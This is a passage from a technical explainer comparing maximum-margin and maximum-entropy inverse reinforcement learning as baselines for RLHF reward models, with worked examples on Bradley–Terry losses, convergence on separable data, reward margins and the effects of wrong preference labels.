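| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that maximum entropy's lead is statistically significant on every measure. The maximum-entropy model also gave the drivers' actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-based model did, on geometric average. Maximum margin planning can't be scored on that measure because it doesn't produce probabilities.

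The result supports their objection to margins but is less clear evidence for maximum entropy in particular. The action-based model closes about two thirds of the gap between maximum margin planning and maximum entropy, so most of the improvement seems to come from treating drivers as partly random, which both probabilistic models do. The experiment also measured prediction rather than reward recovery. The learned weights can be read as penalties in seconds, such as a fixed 1.4 seconds for each road segment, but they could not be checked because the drivers' true penalties were unknown.

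### Random outcomes

All this assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes. Otherwise the entropy of the trajectories includes the randomness of the environment as well as the person's, and maximising it favours actions with uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a slow, safe path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. The original formula, extended to this case, treats the lucky outcome as something the agent can select with a penalty of log 2, about 0.7 units of reward. It can therefore predict that an impatient agent will take the shortcut.

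Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knows at each step. Snoswell and colleagues later rigorously derived the original formula for random environments, but they left the formula unchanged, so the problem with gambling remains. When outcomes are certain, as they are in text generation, the causal and original versions are equivalent.

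### From all trajectories to two outputs

The exponential form works for any set of options, and Jeon and colleagues use it for demonstrations and comparisons alike. For outputs a and b, it gives

P(a preferred) = exp(R(a)/τ) / (exp(R(a)/τ) + exp(R(b)/τ))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(a)/τ) turns this into

P(a preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where Δ = R(a) − R(b). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The temperature τ sets how reliably people pick the better output. For a reward gap of 1, they do so 88% of the time if τ is 0.5, 73% if τ is 1, and 55% if τ is 5. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability gives the logistic loss for the pair, log(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)).

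Jeon and colleagues also derive the exponential form directly for choices. They show that if a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average, the highest-entropy distribution over those choices is exponential. A larger ε means a higher temperature.

If a person's choices from the full set of outputs follow the exponential form, we can go from all outputs to two without approximation. Given that the person chose either a or b, the odds between them are P(a)/P(b). Z(θ), the sum over 10⁴⁷⁰ answers, cancels in this ratio, so we can compute the odds from the two rewards alone.

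Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, formalise the link between maximum-entropy IRL and RLHF through the Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of any length. In that model, a person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what is left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each option's reward. With two options, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. They point out that maximum-entropy IRL assumes the same model of choice, and use this to prove the first bound on how much data it needs.

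They also analyze a shortcut that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that fitting the pairs and fitting the full ranking both converge on the true weights, in the directions in which the compared answers differ. Fitting the full ranking uses the data more efficiently.

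Bradley–Terry is an assumption about people when humans judge the pairs, but for model-built pairs it follows from the training, at least in the ideal case. The odds on which answer the aligned model wrote then have the Bradley–Terry form, with β as the temperature. In that case the logistic loss is the correct likelihood for the labels, which is an advantage over the hinge loss.

### Feature matching within pairs

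The gradient keeps its old form when the choice set shrinks to two. If the current weights give the preferred output a probability of p, the expected features of the choice are

p × h(preferred output) + (1 − p) × h(other output)

Subtracting this from the features of the preferred output leaves (1 − p)x, where x is the difference vector. With τ = 1, this is the pair's contribution to the gradient of the log-likelihood. The contribution is close to zero when the weights already predict the preference with near certainty, and close to x when their prediction is badly wrong.

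If weights exist that bring the total to zero, the chosen outputs have, in total, exactly the features the model expects. For example, if ten people compare the same two answers and eight prefer a, the best fit gives a a probability of 0.8. The match holds for the sum over all pairs and not necessarily for each one. The norm penalty makes it slightly inexact, because the minimum is then where

θ = the sum over pairs of (1 − p)x

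so the remaining mismatch in each feature equals that feature's weight.

The original method matches demonstrations, so it is meant to reproduce the demonstrator's average behaviour, including mistakes. Matching within pairs uses comparisons, which show which of two outputs is better even when both are poor, so the fitted reward can rank a new output above everything in the data.

### The usual reward-model loss

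Researchers trained rewards with this loss for years before anyone used it as a maximum-entropy baseline for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The agents learned these tasks without access to the true reward, from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, describes how the learner adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, converts the two totals into a Bradley–Terry probability, and adjusts a neural network to make the observed choices likely. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, says the goal is the same as in IRL, with preferences in place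 of a demonstrator's policy.

T-REX, from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), presented the pairwise approach as a form of IRL. It learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. *SLOT-V* (2022), a robotics paper that adapts T-REX as a baseline, describes the training as classifying which demonstration in a pair is better, with a binary cross-entropy loss. For two options and a Bradley–Terry probability, this is the logistic loss. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, policies trained on T-REX's rewards performed significantly better than the demonstrations used to learn those rewards, as one would expect if rewards learned from comparisons can extrapolate beyond the data.

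RLHF for language models uses the same loss. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the standard reward-model objective as the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, with no separate temperature. The "Max-Entropy IRL" baseline of Patel and colleagues is the logistic loss with τ, and they set τ to 1, which makes the two identical. A paper that reports beating maximum-entropy IRL on preference pairs is therefore reporting an improvement on the usual RLHF reward-model loss. (The entropy bonus that Çağatan and Akgün study is a different use of the phrase, since it rewards a model for varied outputs during policy training and plays no part in inferring the reward.)

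The pairwise baseline omits the sum over all possible outputs that defined the original method, which changes the reward errors that the data can correct. In the original method, if the current reward favours gibberish, gibberish becomes probable, its features enter the expected features, and the gradient pushes their weights down, even without a demonstration of gibberish. In the pairwise version, the expected features come only from the two outputs in each pair. If gibberish never appears in a pair, its reward depends entirely on the features it shares with outputs that do, and the loss does not penalise that reward for being too high.

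### Solving the running example

With τ = 1 and the same norm penalty as before, the method chooses the weights that minimise

½‖θ‖² + the sum over pairs of log(1 + exp(−θ·x))

The difference vectors for pairs A, B and C are again (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1).

| Weights θ | Gaps on A, B, C | Summed logistic loss | ½‖θ‖² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 2, 4 | 0.27 | 1 | 1.27 |
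| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 1, 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 2, 1, 3 | 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (0.79, 0.31) | 1.6, 1.1, 2.7 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The minimum is at about (0.79, 0.31). There the method predicts that people prefer the marked answer with probability 0.83 in pair A, 0.75 in B and 0.94 in C. The matching condition gives a way to check the solution, since (1 − p)x should add up to θ:

- A contributes 0.17 × (2, 0) = (0.34, 0)
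- B contributes 0.25 × (1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25)
- C contributes 0.06 × (3, 1) = (0.19, 0.06)

The total is (0.79, 0.31), allowing for rounding. Every pair contributes, even C, which the weights already predict with 94% confidence. Deleting C would change the solution to about (0.68, 0.28).

Maximum-entropy IRL gives accuracy 2.5 times the weight of courtesy, although the true weights are equal and all three labels are correct. The preferred answers lead by a total of 6 units in accuracy but only 2 in courtesy, so raising the accuracy weight increases the likelihood of the labels more. Even the weights (1, 0), which ignore courtesy, make the labels slightly more likely than (0.5, 0.5), the maximum-margin solution at M = 1.

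More labels would fix this if people chose according to Bradley–Terry with the true weights. They would then pick the better answer about 88% of the time in both pair A and pair B, which corresponds to a gap of 2 in each. Since the gap is 2θ₁ on A and θ₁ + θ₂ on B, the accuracy weight θ₁ and the courtesy weight θ₂ must both be 1. With thousands of such labels, the norm penalty would hardly matter and the method would return weights close to (1, 1). Recovering these weights would depend partly on the 12% of labels that favored the worse answer, and the three labels in the example include none of those.

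## When do the two methods give the same reward?

On the three correctly labelled pairs of the running example, maximum margin with M = 1 gave accuracy and courtesy equal weight, while maximum entropy gave accuracy 2.5 times as much weight as courtesy. Both methods used the same data, features and norm penalty, so the difference comes from the shape of the loss. The table below compares the two losses with M = τ = 1 and gives the steepness of each, which determines how strongly a pair pulls the weights towards its difference vector.

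| Gap Δ | Hinge loss | Logistic loss | Hinge pull | Logistic pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2.13 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The two losses treat badly misordered pairs almost alike but differ more on pairs that the reward already orders correctly. The hinge loss's gradient with respect to the gap drops to zero once the gap passes 1, whereas the logistic loss's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero. A gradient of 0.05 hardly matters for one pair, but a thousand such pairs with similar difference vectors together affect the reward about as much as 50 badly misordered ones. Many easy pairs can therefore shape the maximum-entropy reward while having no effect on the maximum-margin one.

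### Strength and direction of preference

Suppose many people judge the same pair, a share p of them prefers the first output, and the gap can take any value. The average logistic loss is then lowest at

Δ = τ·log(p/(1 − p))

With τ = 1, the reward gap is 0.20 if 55% of people prefer the first output and 2.94 if 95% do. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps back to 55% and 95%, so the reward is calibrated, meaning that its gaps predict how often people choose each output.

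The hinge loss gives Δ = M in both cases. While the gap is between −M and M, raising it by one unit reduces the loss by p for the judges who preferred the first output and increases it by 1 − p for the others, so the total loss falls whenever the first group is a majority. Above M, the majority's loss is zero and the minority's loss keeps rising. The fit therefore recovers the direction of the preference but not its strength, as with the commuter's two roads.

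The hinge loss doesn't reflect the strength of preference because it has a sharp corner, not because it uses a margin. The squared hinge loss, which some ranking support vector machines use, also has a margin but gives a reward gap of Δ = M(2p − 1). With M = 1, the gaps for the same two pairs (p = 0.55 and p = 0.95) are 0.10 and 0.90. These gaps reflect the strength of preference, though on a different scale from those the logistic loss gives.

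*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard result about classification to preference losses. If each pair's gap can vary freely, the hinge, logistic and squared losses all recover which output the majority prefers, but they can give gaps of drastically different sizes. The paper conjectures that part of this result also holds for ordinary rewards, where each output has a single score, so the gaps constrain each other.

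For the hinge loss, this can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose people compare three outputs, a, b and c, with each pair compared equally often. Of these people, 70% prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c, and 74% prefer a to c, as Bradley–Terry predicts when the reward gap is 0.85 between a and b and 0.20 between b and c. The logistic loss recovers those gaps. The hinge loss with M = 1 puts a exactly 1 above b and gives b and c the same score. Raising b's lead over c by one unit would reduce the loss on that pair by 0.10, but it would also push a's lead over c past 1, which would increase the loss by 0.26 because 26% of people prefer c to a.

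The size of the gaps between rewards matters for some uses and not others. Picking the best of several finished answers requires only their order. RLHF weighs the reward against drift from the base model, so the size of the gaps affects the result. Working out how much courtesy is worth in units of accuracy also requires the gaps to be in the right proportion.

The case for the logistic loss depends on people choosing roughly as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues object in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* that real preferences may not fit any such model. They instead treat comparisons as linear constraints on the reward, much as margin methods do, and construct an example in which their approach identifies the best policy but maximum likelihood fails. *Cal-DPO* (2024) also describes not requiring Bradley–Terry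 as a potential advantage of the hinge and squared losses.

Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so nobody observes p directly. Fitting with the logistic loss therefore estimates preference strength from other pairs with similar features, and the features limit the accuracy of that estimate.

### When some reward satisfies every pair

The two methods converge to the same reward when the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights puts every pair in the right order. Without a norm penalty, the logistic loss then has no minimum, because doubling those weights widens the reward gap in every pair and so lowers the loss.

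Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go. After t steps of gradient descent they are roughly

θ ≈ θ* × log t

where θ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. This is the maximum-margin solution when no slack is in use. The weights grow without limit, but their direction tends to the maximum-margin direction, which in the running example is (1, 1).

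This happens because the logistic pull of a pair with a large gap Δ is close to exp(−Δ). Once the weights have grown enough that one pair has a gap of 10 and another a gap of 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. Late in training, only the pairs with the smallest gaps still move the weights, and those pairs determine the maximum-margin solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes this stage as one in which the norm of the weights grows while their direction slowly rotates towards the margin solution.

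Shrinking the norm penalty towards zero has the same effect. Soudry and colleagues credit this result to Rosset and colleagues (2004) and add that with a fixed penalty, the logistic solution is generally not a maximum-margin one. The running example shows how much the penalty's strength changes the ratio of the accuracy weight to the courtesy weight. The penalty used so far has a strength of 1.

| Penalty strength | Maximum-margin weights | Ratio | Maximum-entropy weights | Ratio |
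|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.06, 0.02) | 3.0 | (0.029, 0.010) | 3.0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | (0.79, 0.31) | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | (2.62, 1.54) | 1.7 |
| 0.000001 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | (6.97, 5.20) | 1.3 |

The methods also agree at the top of the table, where a very heavy penalty keeps every gap near zero. With gaps this small, all pairs influence the weights about equally under either loss, so both methods return weights proportional to the sum of the difference vectors, (6, 2), whatever the true reward is.

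The two methods converge very slowly as the penalty weakens. Even with a penalty a million times weaker, maximum entropy still gives accuracy 1.3 times the weight of courtesy. Gradient descent with no penalty is no quicker. With a step size of 0.1, it needs about 100,000 steps to reduce the ratio to 1.6, by which point the summed loss is only 0.00005, and over two billion steps to reach 1.3. Soudry and colleagues prove that the error in direction after t steps usually shrinks in proportion to 1/log t. Convergence can be even slower for a rare class of datasets that includes the running example, because pair A sits exactly on the margin without being a support vector.

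*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the theorem's limit holds for a large family of losses whose tails shrink fast enough, including the logistic loss, but not for losses with heavier tails. The optimiser matters too. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, on a small dataset with one feature stretched 20-fold. After two million passes through the data, it had not reached the maximum-margin direction.

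### When to stop training

The direction keeps changing long after every pair is in the right order, so the choice of when to stop training is part of the method. There are reasonable arguments for stopping early and for stopping late.

Soudry and colleagues argue for continuing to train. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Between passes 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the growing weights had made it more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise monitoring the held-out error rate instead of the loss. This advice is sensible for a reward that only has to rank outputs. But if the gaps between rewards have to predict the strength of preferences, a rising held-out loss is a problem, because the predicted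 probabilities are getting worse.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) argue for stopping early. They study noisy labels that follow a logistic model, with at least as many independent features as examples. Such data are always separable, however random the labels. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the dataset grows, but if training runs to convergence, some error remains however large the dataset. In their simulation, with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the error rate on new data also rose once the model fitted every training label. This differs from the CIFAR-10 result, probably because the simulated labels were much noisier. Their proof uses the true weights to choose the stopping time, so it shows that a good time exists but not how to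 find it in practice.

Preference data can easily be linearly separable. With GPT-3's 12,288 features, a linear reward can fit any labels on up to 12,288 pairs if the difference vectors are linearly independent. Patel and colleagues' 20,000 pairs exceed that number, so a linear reward isn't guaranteed to separate them.

Wu and colleagues show that for smooth convex losses, each early-stopping time has a matching norm-penalty strength that gives weights within 45° of the early-stopped ones. This guarantee is too loose to treat early stopping and a norm penalty as interchangeable, because the weights (1, 0), which ignore courtesy, are exactly 45° from (1, 1), which value it as much as accuracy.

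### Are the two baselines independent checks?

Agreement between the two baselines is weaker evidence for a reward than it seems, although they penalise gaps differently, which was the reason for using both. Both methods start from the same difference vectors, and on separable data a lightly penalised logistic fit approaches the maximum-margin solution whether or not that solution is right. A heavy penalty also makes them agree. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret without knowing the penalty and the length of training, since agreement changes in the table above while the true reward and the labels stay fixed.

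The names of the baselines can also mislead. Patel and colleagues write both losses without a norm penalty, and minimising an unpenalised hinge loss need not give the widest margin. The loss is zero for any weights that give every pair a gap of at least M, so training stops at the first such weights it reaches. In the running example, with M = 1, gradient descent on the hinge loss from zero with very small steps ends at (0.67, 0.33), which makes accuracy count twice as much as courtesy. Gradient descent on the unpenalised maximum-entropy loss, however, does tend to the maximum-margin direction. A researcher who wants to check one baseline against the other should report results over a range of penalties or stopping times.

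### Losses that combine the two

Some reward models add a margin to the logistic loss:

log(1 + exp(−(Δ − m)/τ))

A pair now needs a reward gap larger by m to reach the same loss, but the loss curve never becomes flat, so pairs that already exceed the margin keep some influence. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, set m according to how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. It used a smaller set of margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a larger set (3, 2, 1 and 0) for the four levels of preference, from strongest to weakest.

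The margin improved accuracy on pairs where one answer was clearly better, and the larger margin improved it further. Adding a margin also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes. With a margin, the Bradley–Terry formula no longer recovers the original preference shares from the reward gaps. For example, with m = τ = 1 for every judgment, the pair where 55% of people prefer one answer gets a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.20, and the pair where 95% do gets 3.90 instead of 2.94.

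Meta later dropped the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its benefit diminished as the amount of data grew. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried the hinge loss and several other losses designed to widen the reward gap between preferred and rejected responses, but used the standard Bradley–Terry loss for its reward model.

Recent research on margins has mostly studied how to set them for each pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) derives them from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger, and *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) adjusts them for tasks where the quality of an answer is subjective. *AMaPO* (2025), which also uses adaptive margins, describes an earlier method that sets the margin from the difference in reward that a separate reward model assigns to the pair.

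Tang and colleagues group the pure losses into one family, in which each method applies a convex function to the reward gap. The same functions can train a language model directly, using the model's probabilities in place of the reward. Direct Preference Optimization does this with the logistic loss, SLiC with the hinge loss, and IPO with the squared loss.

The difference between the tails also matters in this setting. Tang and colleagues trained a small policy to choose among three answers, using data that always favoured the first over the second and the second over the third. With the logistic loss, the policy came to always choose the first answer, although the method is supposed to keep it near its starting point. The hinge and squared losses kept it closer, because widening the gap eventually stops lowering them. On a summarisation task with language models, however, the choice of loss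 mattered less than the choice of β, which sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. All the losses reached similar peak quality once the researchers had tuned β.

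## What happens when some of the preference labels are wrong?

Every label in the running example has been correct so far, but real preference data contain many wrong ones. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often a preference label contradicts a more trusted judgment, such as an expert's. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models, the estimates are 19 to 37% for crowd workers and 15 to 34% for language models used as judges. For reward models, they are 21 to 37% across four other datasets.

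Other estimates give only the rate at which annotators agree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and the people who labelled OpenAI's training data agreed with each other on 72.6%.

Agreement rates don't directly give error rates, because two annotators who disagree can't both be wrong. If each makes mistakes independently with probability e, the probability that both are right or both are wrong, and so agree, is (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 72.6% implies that each annotator is wrong about 16% of the time. Anthropic's 63% agreement between crowd workers and researchers implies that the crowd workers are wrong 37% of the time if the researchers are always right, but about 25% of the time if both groups are equally unreliable. These calculations also assume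 that every pair has a right answer.

### Which errors average out?

Some wrong labels are random slips, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. A slip is equally likely on every pair, however different the two answers are.

Other errors occur mainly on pairs whose answers are similarly good. Wang and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind, so an annotator's choice is nearly random. An annotator is much less likely to err on another of their pairs, in which one answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other offers it. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, and maximum entropy uses it to estimate the size of the reward gap. Model-built pairs have the same pattern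 of errors when training is ideal.

Annotators can also disagree because they want different things. If one answer is more accurate and the other more courteous, two careful people may choose differently without either making a mistake. Their labels count as noise only if a single reward is supposed to fit both people.

Shared bias is the most serious case. Suppose all the judges choose as if courtesy counted twice as much as accuracy, although the reward we want to recover weights the two equally. They will agree with each other more often than judges who make random errors, so the dataset will look clean. But a reward learned from their labels will also give courtesy twice the weight of accuracy, and more labels from the same judges would make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

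Collecting more labels of the same kind helps with every kind of error here except shared bias, which it can't average out. If slips affect fewer than half the labels on each pair, the majority is correct. Errors on close pairs shrink in the same way. When annotators genuinely disagree, more labels show how the group is divided.

Changing the source of the labels can introduce a new bias. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar cite noisy preference labels as one reason to learn from demonstrations instead. They warn that a reward model trained to tell experts' answers from a language model's may pick up on differences between the two sources that have nothing to do with quality. To reduce this risk, they first train a language model on the demonstrations and use its answers as the good examples. Pairs built from an aligned model and its base model carry a similar risk, because the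 label depends only on which model wrote the answer.

### One reversed label

We can see what a wrong label does by adding a fourth pair to the running example. It compares the same two answers as pair B, but the annotator chose the other one, so its difference vector is (−1, −1). The table shows the effect on both methods, with M = τ = 1 and the usual norm penalty. The last two rows cover the cases where the reversed label is on pair A instead and where there are many more correct labels.

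| Data | Maximum-margin weights | Maximum-entropy weights |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.79, 0.31) |
| A, B, C and a reversed B | (0.50, 0) | (0.63, −0.11) |
| A, B, C and a reversed A | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.30, 0.50) |
| Ten copies each of A, B, C and one reversed B | (0.50, 0.50) | (1.51, 0.44) |

With a reversed B, the courtesy weight vanishes under maximum margin. If the gap on pair B is g, the gap on the reversed pair is −g, and while g lies between −1 and 1 their combined hinge loss is

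(1 − g) + (1 + g) = 2

The total is the same for any g in that range, so the two labels cancel and only pairs A and C affect the weights. Pair A reaches the margin at an accuracy weight of 0.5. At that weight, pair C has a gap of 1.5 even with a courtesy weight of zero. A nonzero courtesy weight would increase the norm penalty without reducing any loss, so the method sets it to zero.

The logistic losses of B and its reverse have their lowest sum when g is zero, because one vote each way is best fitted by a 50% chance of either choice, so the two losses don't cancel. Pairs A and C still require a positive accuracy weight, so lowering the courtesy weight brings θ₁ + θ₂ closer to zero with the least added loss, and the courtesy weight ends up slightly negative. The fitted reward therefore penalises courtesy, although the true reward gives it the same weight as accuracy and three of the four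 labels are correct.

Without the norm penalty, the logistic fit has no finite solution. The weights grow without limit along (1, −1), where the gap on B stays at zero and the gaps on A and C keep increasing. The losses on B and its reverse stay at 0.69 each, the lowest they can jointly reach, while the loss on the other two pairs approaches zero. The earlier result that the logistic fit approaches the maximum-margin direction does not apply here because no reward can order both B and its reverse correctly. The unpenalised hinge loss reaches its minimum of 2 both at (0.5, 0.5), which has the right ratio, and at (1, −1), which penalises courtesy.

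Four pairs are too few to rank the methods. Maximum margin looks more robust in the table, but with A reversed, as with the original three pairs, it recovers the correct ratio partly because B's difference vector happens to point in a favorable direction. In the last row, B has ten correct labels and one wrong one, so the wrong label has no effect on maximum margin. It does affect maximum entropy, because one disagreeing label in eleven suggests a smaller reward gap. Without the wrong label, the maximum-entropy weights would be (1.63, 0.82).

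### Flips in a large dataset

With plenty of labels, single errors stop mattering and the error rate takes over. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1, and then a random fraction ε of their labels gets reversed. With σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), the share of labels that favour the first output is

(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

The logistic loss converts this share back into a gap as if no labels had been flipped. If each gap can take any value, the recovered gaps are as follows.

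| True gap | Recovered gap at ε = 0.1 | Recovered gap at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 0.85 |

Random label flips shrink the reward gaps that maximum-entropy IRL recovers, the largest most of all, but keep them in the same order. At a flip rate of 10%, agreement on any pair can't exceed 90%, so no recovered gap exceeds log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The hinge loss in maximum-margin IRL recovers only which output the majority favours, and random flips don't change that as long as the flip rate ε is below a half.

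In the running example, this compression does little harm. If thousands of people judge each of the three pairs and 10% of the labels are flipped, maximum entropy gives weights of about (0.61, 0.61) and maximum margin gives (0.50, 0.50). Both have the right ratio. Maximum entropy recovers it because A and B have the same true gap, so the flips shrink both equally.

The ratio of the weights changes when the true gaps are unequal. Suppose that some pairs differ only in accuracy, by 5 units, and others only in courtesy, by 1 unit, and that the true weights are again (1, 1). At a flip rate of 10%, the recovered gaps are 2.14 and 0.78, so the recovered weights are 2.14/5 = 0.43 for accuracy and 0.78 for courtesy. If one new answer is 1.5 units more accurate but 1 unit less courteous than another, its true reward is 0.5 higher, but its recovered reward is 0.13 lower. Random flips have reversed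 the ranking of this new pair, although every training pair is still in the right order. Maximum margin does worse, with or without flips, because it gives both kinds of pair a gap of 1, which makes courtesy count five times as much as accuracy.

A higher flip rate ε also increases the number of labels needed. Random flips multiply the difference between the two outputs' vote shares by 1 − 2ε. Detecting a small preference with the same confidence therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%.

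### Why one bad label can pull so hard

Both losses are convex in the gap, so their slope never becomes gentler as the gap becomes more negative. A pair that the reward gets badly wrong therefore influences the weights at least as much as one that it gets slightly wrong. This helps to correct a poor reward, but it does harm when the label is wrong. If the answers in a pair are very different, a reversed label produces a large negative gap under the true reward, and both methods will distort the weights to reduce it.

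The distortion can persist even with unlimited data. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio devised a set of examples that shows this for classifiers, and a rescaled version works for preference pairs. Suppose the true reward depends only on accuracy, and the correctly labelled pairs have these difference vectors:

- (20, 0)
- (1, 5)
- (1, −1), which occurs twice

The weights (1, 0) order all four pairs correctly and give each a gap of at least 1. If we collect a very large number of labels on each pair, reverse 10% of them at random, and fit the weights with a negligible norm penalty, maximum entropy returns about (0.15, 0.18) and maximum margin with M = 1 returns (0.05, 0.19). Both rewards give courtesy more weight than accuracy and order two of the four pairs incorrectly.

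The first pair causes the problem because its gap under the weights (1, 0) is 20, so each reversed copy has a gap of −20 and a very high loss. Both methods reduce that loss by cutting the accuracy weight. They then need a courtesy weight to fit the second pair, and this makes them rank the last two pairs incorrectly. A correct label on the first pair does little to prevent this, since the hinge loss stops falling once the gap exceeds 1 and the logistic loss hardly falls any further.

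### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect language models by controlling the error rate in two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller, 770-million-parameter model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with error rates from 5 to 50% and trained the smaller model on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization.

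Three methods produced the errors. The first reversed labels at random. The second drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model and raised the temperature until enough labels were wrong. The third added Gaussian noise to each answer's score before comparing the scores, which imitates labelling by an inaccurate reward model.

The measure of success was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer scored higher than the original model's. When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, a 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time at a 45% error rate, but with completely random labels it did worse than the original. The win rate drops sharply near 50%, as expected from the factor 1 − 2ε, which halves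 as the error rate ε rises from 40% to 45%.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of error at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. That is too broad, because none of their three types is a shared bias. Although the Gaussian errors come from faulty scores, they are unrelated to any feature of the answers and average out over many pairs. A labeller that consistently overrates long answers could have the same error rate and do much more lasting damage. The experiment measures how well the trained model performs, so it can't show whether the weights of a recovered reward would be right.

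*B-Pref* tests two algorithms that use the logistic loss on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks with simulated robots. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from correct labels, but they often performed poorly when the simulated teacher reversed 10% of its labels or chose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The poor results with the Bradley–Terry teacher may seem surprising, because the logistic loss assumes such a teacher. A likely explanation is that this assumption guarantees good results only with many labels, and the algorithms had a limited budget of comparisons.

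Joselowitz and colleagues describe their maximum-margin rewards as robust to noise, but they tested this by adding Gaussian noise to a learned reward, not by training on wrong labels. They then measured how well the reward still separated toxic from non-toxic text. The reward from their 70-million-parameter model kept its accuracy up to a noise level of 0.005 and lost some at 0.01, while the reward from the 410-million-parameter model stayed stable. They describe the noise in one place as added to the scores, but in the larger models it probably went into the weights. Average scores for toxic and non-toxic text differed by about 10 in the 70-million-parameter model, so an error of 0.01 in a score could hardly matter.

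In either case the training labels stayed the same, so the test does not measure how maximum-margin IRL copes with wrong ones. The test is also an unreliable measure of a reward's quality, because rewards learned from poorly trained models looked insensitive to noise too, but only because their scores were so large. The smaller model's reward gave scores of around 410 and classified text with 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

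### Building errors into the loss

Christiano and colleagues allowed for errors by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Their reason was that people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the chance of a mistake falls to almost zero. A random answer is right half the time, so their assumption corresponds to a flip rate of 5%. The loss for a pair becomes

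−log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)), with ε = 0.05

This loss never exceeds −log(0.05), or about 3, so it is no longer convex. The table compares how strongly this loss, the ordinary logistic loss, and the sigmoid loss 1 − σ(Δ) affect the weights.

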